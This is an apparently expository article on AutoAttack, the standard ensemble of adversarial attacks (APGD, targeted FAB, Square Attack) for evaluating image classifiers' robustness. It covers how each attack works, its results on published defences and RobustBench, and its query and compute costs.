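Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits and the absolute values of the gradient difference add up to 50. Moving every pixel value by t in the most harmful direction cuts the lead by 50t, so the boundary should lie at t = 0.04, or about 10 pixel levels. If the image can't reach the hyperplane within the allowed pixel range, FAB moves it to the corner of that range closest to the hyperplane.

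The weight α pulls the search back towards the original image. Without it, each step would go to the boundary nearest to the current point, and the search could drift far from x. FAB sets α to ‖δₖ‖ / (‖δₖ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), with a cap of 0.1. If xₖ is 0.01 from the hyperplane and x is 0.04 from it, the formula gives 0.2 and the cap reduces it to 0.1. The cap is low because the linear approximation holds only near xₖ, and x may be some distance away. The factor η, set at 1.05, makes each move overshoot by 5%, which helps the search cross the real boundary.

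The step back in the last stage moves adversarial examples closer to the original image. An adversarial example 10 pixel levels from the original moves to 9 levels, and the next iteration searches for the boundary from there. Over many iterations, the search follows the boundary towards the original. DeepFool, an earlier attack built on the same linear approximation, has neither the pull nor the step back, and it stops at the first misclassified point it finds. In tests on MNIST, adding each of these features to DeepFool made it stronger.

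In the paper, each FAB run ends with a short interpolation between x and the best adversarial example, to reduce the distance slightly further. The FAB code by Croce (2019) that AutoAttack uses omits this step. AutoAttack needs only a yes-or-no result for each image, so the code counts FAB as successful if it found any misclassified point within ε, though the search itself may go outside that limit.

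### Where FAB helps and where it fails

Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the distance in the example, because 200/5,000 equals 2/50. FAB therefore avoids the scaling problem that undermines cross-entropy, and it has no step size to choose. The FAB paper demonstrates this on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. PGD with cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million brought accuracy under PGD down to 12.9% with one step size and 2.5% with another. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

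FAB's advantage over PGD is smaller on models with well-behaved gradients. With 100 restarts each, FAB reduced average robust accuracy to 45.47% on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity limits, and PGD reduced it to 46.07%. The gap was wider for l2, with 35.57% for FAB and 44.94% for PGD. On a simplified version of ImageNet, PGD did better by about one percentage point under both norms.

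FAB still relies on the gradient to describe how the network behaves near an input, and for some networks the gradient doesn't do this reliably. k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, makes the network's output jump as the input changes. Croce and Hein found that targeted FAB didn't break a single image, leaving accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

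### Why AutoAttack aims FAB at one class at a time

To find the nearest hyperplane, the untargeted attack needs the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel value at each iteration. For K classes and d input values, that is K × d numbers per image, or 30,720 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and the usual 224-by-224 colour images, it is about 150 million numbers, which take up some 600 megabytes in single precision.

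The targeted form fixes one wrong class t in advance and needs only the gradient of z_t − z_y, which has d entries regardless of the number of classes. The target only determines which hyperplane the attack approaches, so the attack still succeeds if the image ends up in a different wrong class.

Targeted FAB left a lower robust accuracy than untargeted FAB on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, even though it gives up the choice of the nearest boundary. They compared nine targets with five restarts of the untargeted attack. CIFAR-10 was the only colour dataset on which they could run both forms. Most differences were below one point. The largest was on a model by Ding and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 47.18% under the untargeted attack and 42.47% under the targeted one. In the same comparison for APGD-DLR, the targeted form gave the lower robust accuracy on 35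 of 36 models.

On MNIST the result was reversed, as it had been for APGD-DLR, and untargeted FAB did better on eight of nine models, by up to 2.3 points. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted forms, because Square Attack was stronger than either of them on MNIST and would make up for the loss.

The choice dates from August 2020, according to Croce and Hein's release notes for the code. Earlier AutoAttack scores come from the untargeted attacks and are not strictly comparable with later ones.

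### Square Attack: random search with coloured squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, set out to build a black-box attack that needs few queries, meaning forward passes through the model. The attack sees the score that the model gives each class and computes the margin

M = z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ,

which is the CW loss with its sign reversed. The margin becomes negative when the model makes a mistake, so the attack tries to lower it. Under an l-infinity limit it works like this:

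1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower the red, green and blue values by ε, choosing the direction for each colour at random.
2. Choose a square of a set size at a random position.
3. For each colour, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square. Then clip the values to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
4. Run the model on the result. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise discard it.
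5. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Nearly every value is at +ε or −ε from the start. Adding 2ε moves a value from the bottom of its range to the top, and clipping keeps a value already at the top in place. Each square therefore receives one of eight colour shifts. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the values at the extremes because successful l-infinity attacks usually end up there. They chose squares because convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and stripes because they found these networks unusually sensitive to them.

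The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as APGD shortens its step. The attack sets p, the share of the image that a square covers, and rounds √(p·w²) to get the side length in pixels, where w is the image width. AutoAttack starts at p = 0.8. The table gives the side lengths for two image sizes.

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side, 32-pixel image (CIFAR-10) | Side, 224-pixel image (ImageNet) |
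|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29 | 200 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 | 142 |
| 50 | 20% | 14 | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 10 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 5 | 35 |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 4 | 25 |

The original schedule is for 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries but does not compress the schedule, so it never reaches those halvings. On CIFAR-10, its smallest squares are 4 pixels wide, compared with 2 in a full run.

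The l2 version needs a different kind of update because the l2 limit applies to the whole perturbation, so a change in one place leaves less room for change elsewhere. It picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the room this frees to change the other. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and gets weaker with distance from them.

Many earlier black-box attacks estimated the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at neighbouring points. Gradient masking hampers these attacks too, because they can't estimate a useful gradient where the loss is flat or jagged over small distances. Square Attack compares images that differ by as much as 16 pixel levels across a whole patch, so the shape of the loss at very small distances matters much less. On ImageNet models, it also needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous l-infinity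 attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search converges on smooth functions when nothing limits the size of the change. The proof doesn't fully cover Square Attack, which does limit the change and uses squares for which one of the proof's assumptions does not directly hold. The attack's results also depend partly on chance, so a larger budget can help a great deal. When Croce and Hein reran it on the k-winners-take-all model with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the model's robust accuracy was 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 20.44% on the full test set in the earlier run.

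### The standard version

The standard version runs the four attacks in a fixed order:

| Order | Attack | Information used | Runs per image | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD-CE | Gradients | 1 | 100 iterations |
| 2 | Targeted APGD-DLR | Gradients | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 4 | Square Attack | Logits only | 1 | 5,000 queries |

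FAB targets the same nine classes as APGD-DLR. It starts every run from the original image, so only the other three attacks involve randomness.

These are the most that any image can receive, and many images receive far less. The program first runs the model on all the unaltered images, marks the ones it gets wrong as not robust, and never attacks them. It passes the rest to APGD-CE in batches, 250 at a time by default. The program then runs the model on the altered images and removes every image that the model now gets wrong. Targeted APGD-DLR receives only the images that remain, and each later attack receives only those that survived the attacks before it. If no images survive, the program stops early.

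FAB's code applies the same rule within the attack. It tries the most likely wrong class first on every image it receives, then the next class on the images that are still unbroken, and so on through all nine wrong classes.

Suppose a model misclassifies 130 of 1,000 unaltered images, and APGD-CE makes it misclassify another 350. Targeted APGD-DLR then runs on the remaining 520. If the model still classifies 490 images correctly after all four attacks, its robust accuracy is 49.0%, because the program divides by all 1,000 images, not just the 870 the model classified correctly before the attacks.

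The order of the attacks has almost no effect on the score. Each attack starts from the original image and does not build on earlier attacks, so apart from chance, the same images would be misclassified in any order. The order does change the number of queries. Setting aside the misclassified images also assumes that the attacker knows the correct labels.

### The per-input worst case

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of the four attacks breaks it. This scoring rule is the per-input worst case. Let cᵢₐ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly after attack a and 0 if it does not, and let a = 0 stand for the unaltered image. For n images,

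robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ.

An evaluator could instead run each attack on the whole test set and report the lowest score, minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢₐ. This score is never lower than the per-input worst case, and it is higher unless one attack breaks every image that any of the others breaks.

The four attacks together can break substantially more images than the best one alone. On one of the bilateral adversarial training models, targeted FAB alone left 29.10% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified, and targeted APGD-DLR alone left 29.73%. APGD-CE and Square Attack were much weaker, leaving 69.62% and 66.77%. All four together left 26.93%, so the other three attacks broke at least 217 images that FAB, the best single attack, did not.

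Croce and Hein give this as one of two reasons for using diverse attacks. The other is that some classifiers completely defeat one or more of the attacks, but in their tests at least one attack always worked well. On k-winners-take-all, it was Square Attack. FAB was the best single attack on five CIFAR-10 models, by at most about 2.4 points.

FAB adds less on more recent models. Melis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on the four models they had used to test random starts. On the three with sound gradients, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most one image in 1,000 beyond those broken by the two APGD attacks, in nearly every configuration. On the fourth, which masks its gradients, the APGD attacks broke 76.7% of the images, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the figure to 86.3%. Three models are a small sample, but these results suggest that Square Attack is worth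 including as a safeguard against masked gradients, while the evidence for including FAB comes mostly from older defences.

### The "plus" version

AutoAttack also has a "plus" version, which includes all the attacks in the standard version but adds others and needs more computation. It runs APGD-CE, untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB with five restarts each, then Square Attack, then the two targeted attacks. Because the score uses the worst result for each input, extra attacks can only lower it, apart from chance. However, untargeted FAB again requires the table of K × d gradients, so this version is impractical for datasets with many classes.

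### Randomised models

Because a single gradient is a poor guide to a randomised model, the "rand" version of AutoAttack computes the gradient 20 times at each point and moves in the average direction:

g = (1/20) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(fⱼ(x), y), where fⱼ is the model under the j-th random draw.

If the draws are independent, averaging 20 of them cuts the random part of the gradient to a little over a fifth of its size in a single draw. This technique is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye and colleagues used it in 2018 to break randomised defences.

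The "rand" version runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR, once each. FAB is unsuitable because it looks for points on or just past the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model restores the correct answer. On JEM-0, a randomised CIFAR-10 model by Grathwohl and colleagues, FAB left 66.48% accuracy, compared with 7.19% for APGD-CE. For their paper, Croce and Hein did test a modified Square Attack that kept a square only if it lowered the margin on average over 20 forward passes, but it was slow and weak. Against a randomised ensemble by Wang and colleagues, it left 78.61% accuracy, compared with 48.81% for APGD-CE.

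Even with averaged gradients, the attack needs a rule for judging success. In the paper, Croce and Hein ran the model five times on each altered image and kept, for each test image, the alteration that the model misclassified most often. The released program runs the model only once. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed this to 20 runs and kept the alteration that the model classified correctly least often. This raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points against diffusion-based purification, a family of defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. The unmodified "rand" version may therefore overstate the robustness of a randomised defence.

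RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding such models. According to its documentation, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, models should have a fully deterministic forward pass because randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

### The l1 version

The original AutoAttack covered only the l-infinity and l2 norms. Croce and Hein (2021) extended it in *Mind the Box* to l1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With an l1 limit of 12, the value they mainly use, an attacker could move twelve pixel values across their whole range and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

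FAB already had an l1 form, but APGD and Square Attack needed adapting because of the limits on pixel values. Earlier l1 versions of PGD first projected onto the l1 limit and then clipped the result to the valid range, which wastes some of the allowed change. For example, a gradient step might raise two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5 by 1.0 and 0.4, when the total allowed change is 1. Projecting first shrinks the changes to 0.8 and 0.2. Clipping then reduces them to 0.1 and 0.2, because a pixel value cannot exceed 1. The exact projection handles both limits at once and gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4.

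The l1 version of APGD also starts with a looser limit, spending 30% of its iterations at three times the permitted ε, 30% at twice ε and the last 40% at ε. It projects the best point inwards each time the limit tightens. Square Attack makes each square three times too strong and then projects it back, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The standard l1 version of AutoAttack makes five runs of APGD-CE instead of one, targets five classes with APGD-DLR instead of nine, and leaves the other two attacks' settings unchanged.

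Croce and Hein tested it on twelve CIFAR-10 models against the per-input worst case of five other l1 attacks. With less than half the computation, it gave a lower robust accuracy on seven of the models at ε = 12 and was within 0.7 points on the other five. Its largest improvement was on the model trained with k-winners-take-all, where it gave 16.9% and the five attacks together gave 20.2%. The two APGD attacks alone had given 27.2% on that model, so the gradient-free search again found adversarial examples that they had missed.

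## What did it find when it was run on published defences?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. Robust accuracy was almost always lower than originally reported, and several classifiers had no robustness at all.

### The 2020 evaluation

The main comparison covers 49 deterministic models for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 43 of them trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l2. Croce and Hein obtained the original networks where they could and retrained the rest from the developers' code. They attacked every model with the same settings. They used 1,000 images for ImageNet and the whole test set for the other datasets.

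For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The median drop was just under 4 percentage points, but some were much larger.

| AutoAttack's score compared with the published one | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.03 points higher | 1 |
| Lower by less than 5 points | 27 |
| Lower by 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| Lower by 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Lower by more than 30 points | 8 |

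Of the 13 models that lost more than 10 points of robust accuracy, six ended at about 1% or less, six ended between 27% and 44%, and k-winners-take-all ended at 18.50%.

These corrections changed which methods looked best. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two highest published figures were 68.7% for adversarial interpolation and 66.9% for bilateral adversarial training. Under AutoAttack these models scored 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of the original adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, which both had appeared to beat. Croce and Hein conclude that the most robust defences were all variations on adversarial training and that extra training data did improve robustness. Larger networks were not always more robust.

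The comparison with published figures is not exact. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, and retraining may explain some of the differences. One of the 13 large drops, from 15.5% to 0.26%, was on a network by Chan and colleagues that Croce and Hein had retrained. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample may leave out some weak defences. These problems could matter for a difference of a point or two, but they can't plausibly account for the many drops of 30 points.

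### Four defences in detail

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that four of the models still classified correctly after each attack, at an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
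| Qin and colleagues | 86.28% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images to their training data. Their network's score fell 3 points, which is typical of the sound defences in the sample, but was still the highest on CIFAR-10 at this limit. APGD-CE alone came within a point of the published figure, and the targeted attacks caused most of the drop.

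The network by Qin and colleagues is the only one of the 49 whose published figure is lower than AutoAttack's, by 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000. Qin and colleagues tested it using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take at most 1,900 iterations in total. This suggests that, on a model with sound gradients, AutoAttack can match an evaluation that uses far more computation.

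On Wang and Zhang's network, trained with bilateral adversarial training, APGD-CE did worse than the original evaluation and Square Attack did about as well. If an evaluator had run only those two, the results of both a gradient attack and a black-box attack would have seemed to confirm the published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Either targeted attack alone would have brought it below 30%.

Pang and colleagues trained their network with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss. APGD-CE reduced its accuracy to only 4 points below the clean level, but targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB each reduced it to zero. They also combined their loss with adversarial training and reported 55.0% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 43.48%, close to the score of Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison is loose because the two networks have different architectures, but it suggests that the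 remaining robustness came from the adversarial training.

### What each attack contributed

The individual attacks' results support Croce and Hein's case for using a diverse set. The next table shows how often each attack alone gave a lower score than the original paper reported. It also shows each attack's largest shortfall, which is the furthest its score was above the best single attack's score on the same model.

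| Attack | Lower than published | Largest shortfall | Model with the largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 21 of 49 | 89.5 points | Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 45 of 49 | 11.9 points | k-winners-take-all |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 58.8 points | k-winners-take-all |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70.9 points | Chan and colleagues |

The shortfalls exclude three CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at less common values of ε. On one of these, an ensemble by Pang and colleagues from 2019, Square Attack left accuracy at 88.55%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 0.01%. Including this model makes Square Attack's worst failure about as bad as APGD-CE's.

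Targeted APGD-DLR is clearly the most reliable of the four attacks. It failed to beat the published figure on only four models, the one by Qin and colleagues and three MNIST models. Square Attack beat the published figure on all nine MNIST models, including those three. The attacks fail on different models. On the network by Chan and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at 58.13% and Square Attack at 71.43%, but both APGD attacks reduced it to about 2% or less. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack did best and FAB found no adversarial examples.

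Pooling the attacks, so that an input counts as broken if any of them breaks it, added much less. On the 36 models whose published figures were within 10 points of AutoAttack's, pooling lowered accuracy by at most 0.51 points compared with the best single attack, and usually by less than 0.1. On the six l2 models it didn't lower accuracy further. Pooling gained more than a point on only five models, all among the 13 with large drops. The main benefit of using diverse attacks is therefore that at least one is likely to work on any given model. On well-trained models, several attacks work and break nearly the same images.

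*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training. FAB and Square Attack succeeded on no inputs where the two APGD attacks had failed.

### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein tested six randomised CIFAR-10 models, three of them at two values of ε, which makes nine cases. They used the averaged gradients described above and took the mean accuracy over five runs.

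| Model | ε | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble by Wang and colleagues | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net without adversarial training | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% |
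| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |

AutoAttack gave a lower score in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven and more than 25 in three. The published figures for JEM are estimates, because its developers had not reported scores at exactly these values of ε. ME-Net was so slow to attack that Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images.

The three JEM models differ in how much randomness they use. In the published figures, the models with more randomness were more robust, with JEM-10 nearly 28 points ahead of JEM-0 at 8/255. Croce and Hein made adversarial examples on JEM-0, without averaging gradients, and reused them on the other two. JEM-10's lead shrank to less than 4 points, so most of it probably came from randomness that had hampered the original attacks.

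### RobustBench

Croce and Hein's results grew into a public AutoAttack leaderboard, which then became the basis for RobustBench. In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe how earlier attempts at a common benchmark fell short. RobustML relied on volunteers to submit attacks on each defence, and too few did. DEEPSEC averaged results over several attacks when it should have taken the worst case.

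RobustBench instead runs one fixed test on every model and accepts stronger results from anyone who finds them. Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack for the fixed test because it combines white-box and black-box attacks, needs no tuning, and had lowered almost all published scores. They said they would replace it if another parameter-free attack consistently did better on many models with a similar amount of computation. The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation.

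The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves and do not rely on developers' figures. Developers must publish a paper and share their trained model, though not necessarily with the public. RobustBench may list a model temporarily without a copy of it, but marks the score as unverified. It excludes three kinds of model that standard attacks handle poorly:

- models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, for example because they round the input first
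- randomised models
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores for some defences to unreliable scores for all.

RobustBench's l-infinity list for CIFAR-10 also gives some evidence of how close AutoAttack comes to true robust accuracy. For eleven of its 98 defended models, the best known figure comes from combining AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn. Adding MultiTargeted lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. For five other models, the gap between AutoAttack's score and the best known figure was larger, up to 11.1 points. Some of these models use unusual components that hinder gradient attacks.

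AutoAttack can be checked more strictly on two networks by Zhang and colleagues, because their training method makes it possible to prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. The proven bound is 93.32% for their MNIST network, where AutoAttack's score is 93.96%, and 32.24% for their CIFAR-10 network, where the score is 32.64%. True robust accuracy must lie between the bound and the score, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 points on these networks. Most networks have no such bound, and AutoAttack could be further off on them.

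### The leading scores

The table gives the top entries by best known robust accuracy on four of RobustBench's lists as of late 2026. The figures for the last three come from the documentation by Croce and colleagues.

| Dataset and limit | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
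| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading CIFAR-10 l-infinity network comes from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it on 300 million synthetic images. It scores about 14 points higher than the best network at the same limit in the 2020 evaluation, which was by Carmon and colleagues and now ranks 36th. An attacker can still make the leading network misclassify about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

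A modified version of the same network, called MeanSparse, scores higher on AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It ranks second because APGD, adapted to get usable gradients through the added component, lowered its score to 73.10%. The ImageNet leader, from a method called MIMIR, is 0.12 points ahead of the next entry. RobustBench's instructions for reproducing ImageNet scores use 5,000 images, so that lead amounts to six images.

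The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has not changed for some time. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust training loses, counts 98 l-infinity models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. A more robust network could exist but not be listed.

A high rank does not necessarily mean a better training method. Each of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries was either trained on at least 20 million synthetic images or builds on a network that was. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) object that the leaderboard mixes different architectures, training schedules and amounts of data, so readers can't tell what caused an improvement. They also warn that very large synthetic datasets may blur the distinction between training and test images and make models look more robust than they are.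 Their benchmark gives every method the same network and no extra data. Its best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is 50.49%, more than 23 points below the leaderboard's top entry. They don't blame AutoAttack for these problems, and they use it as one of their main measures.

### AutoAttack in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for new defences. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) call it the "community-standard ensemble attack" and use it for every robust accuracy they report. Other researchers run it alongside older attacks, and the results show why they keep using it.

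Pan and Yao tested each method with both 50-iteration PGD and AutoAttack. Under PGD, LIET, a fast training method, scored 55.97%, ahead of ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights at 54.17%. AutoAttack reversed the order, with LIET at 49.99% and the slower method at 50.49%. The two attacks differed more on another method, ELLE, which averaged 47.19% under PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25 points over three training runs, which suggests that one of the three networks had almost no robustness and that PGD largely failed to reveal this.

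Combining several older attacks narrows the gap with AutoAttack but doesn't close it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs the fast gradient sign method, two lengths of PGD and an attack with the CW loss on each input, and counts the input as robust only if all of them fail. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 49.73% accuracy under this combination and 48.10% under AutoAttack.

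Researchers who don't work on defences also use AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applies it to RobustBench's ImageNet models in a study of whether robust networks sort images the way people do.

Some published "AutoAttack" scores don't come from the standard version. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

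The "rand" version is also still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a randomised defence that uses no adversarial training. This score is not comparable with that of RobustBench's leader, which is almost 3 points lower, because the two come from different versions of the test.

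## How many queries does an evaluation take?

The number of queries an AutoAttack evaluation takes depends mainly on how many images the model keeps classifying correctly. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. An image that survives all four attacks takes almost 10,000 queries, while an image that the model gets wrong before any attack takes one. Testing a robust model can therefore take more than 30 times as many queries as testing a model with no robustness.

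### The count for one surviving image

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes that each attack makes with its default settings.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 19% |
| Targeted FAB | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 | 28% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 51% |
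| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 | 100% |

Each APGD iteration needs one forward pass for the loss and one backward pass for the gradient, so a run of 100 iterations takes 200 passes and nine runs take 1,800. FAB also makes nine runs of 100 iterations, but it takes more than 1,800 passes because it runs the model a second time in each iteration, to check whether the model misclassifies the new point, and three more times for each target class.

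Measurements by Melis and colleagues agree with this count. On a CIFAR-10 network with 67.8% robust accuracy, FAB added 1,850 passes per test image on average. Only 67.8% of the images reached FAB, so FAB used about 2,729 passes on average for each of those.

### Images that leave the test early

APGD-CE uses about 200 passes on each image it breaks. APGD completes all 100 iterations even if the image is misclassified at iteration 3, and the program removes the image only afterwards.

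If targeted APGD-DLR succeeds instead, the total is between 400 and 2,000 passes, depending on how many target classes it tries before one works. The program never attacks an image that the model already misclassifies, so that image takes only one forward pass.

### Measured averages

*Adversarial Frontiers* reports the average number of passes per image for 30 robust models, each tested on 1,000 images under three norms. Where robust accuracy was zero, the average was between 183 and 198 passes. The highest averages were 6,691 passes under l-infinity, for a model with 67.8% robust accuracy, and 7,566 under l2, for a model with 77.1%.

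Between these extremes the cost rises almost in a straight line. A line fitted to the 30 l-infinity results is

passes per image ≈ 175 + 96R, where R is robust accuracy in per cent.

The next table compares the line with some of the measurements.

| Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy | Measured passes per image | Passes from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.0% | 195 | 175 |
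| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27.7% | 2,794 | 2,834 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 44.1% | 4,415 | 4,409 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 58.6% | 5,799 | 5,801 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 67.8% | 6,691 | 6,684 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 77.1% | 7,566 | 7,577 |

The line is calculated from the paper's data and does not appear in the paper. It comes within 50 passes of the measured average on all 30 l-infinity results, and within about 100 on the l2 and l1 results. At R = 100 it gives 9,775 passes, the estimated number for one surviving image, which is within 1% of Melamed and colleagues' count. At R = 0 it gives 175, a little under the 200 passes of APGD-CE, because some images are misclassified before any attack and need almost no passes. All ten ImageNet results fall slightly below the line, probably because robust ImageNet networks misclassify more unaltered images.

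The norm affects the number of passes only by changing robust accuracy. The 44.1% and 77.1% rows in the table describe the same network, which took many more passes to test under l2 because it was much more robust there. The ten APGD runs in the l1 version also total 2,000 passes.

The line underestimates the number of passes when a late attack breaks many images. For the k-winners-take-all network, which ended at 13.7% robust accuracy, it predicts about 1,490 passes per image, but Melis and colleagues measured 1,766. Square Attack broke almost a tenth of the images, and each had already gone through 4,727 passes of the other three attacks.

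### A full test set

If a network has 67.8% robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 6,780 of them withstand every attack. At 9,727 passes each, those images need about 66 million passes. *Adversarial Frontiers* includes two networks with this score, and their measured averages of 6,687 and 6,691 passes per image give a total of about 67 million for the whole test set. The other 3,220 images therefore account for only about a million passes, and more than 98% of the computation goes to the images that withstand every attack.

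A PGD test takes far fewer passes than AutoAttack. *Robust Principles* (2023), a study of network architectures, reports results for both AutoAttack and 20-step PGD. Twenty steps take 40 passes per image, or 400,000 for the whole test set, which is about 170 times fewer than AutoAttack takes on the example network. PGD takes almost the same number of passes however robust the model is, but AutoAttack takes far fewer on weak models. On a network with no robustness, AutoAttack takes only about five times as many passes as PGD.

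The 67 million passes in a full AutoAttack evaluation can be small compared with the compute used for training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, using ten PGD steps for each. Those steps alone took at least 6 billion passes, so the evaluation added little more than 1%.

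*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, by contrast, adds a new final stage to existing robust networks and trains it for only one epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With ten attack steps per image, this training takes roughly a million passes through the network, and a full evaluation would take more than 60 times as many. Researchers who modify other people's networks therefore have the strongest reason to look for shortcuts in evaluation.

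### Running times

The time per pass varies greatly between networks. Melis and colleagues timed AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the l-infinity limit, using one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The times below are cumulative, so the last column is the time for the whole test.

| Network | Robust accuracy | APGD-CE | With targeted APGD-DLR | With FAB | With Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
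| PreActResNet-18 | 58.6% | 19 s | 140 s | 307 s | 545 s |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 67.8% | 73 s | 556 s | 1,257 s | 2,452 s |
| XCiT-L12 | 58.0% | 214 s | 1,392 s | 3,109 s | 6,041 s |

At these speeds, all 10,000 test images would take about 1.5 hours on PreActResNet-18, 6.8 hours on WideResNet-28-10 and 16.8 hours on XCiT-L12, a vision transformer. The transformer took 11 times as long as PreActResNet-18, although both used about 5,750 passes per image.

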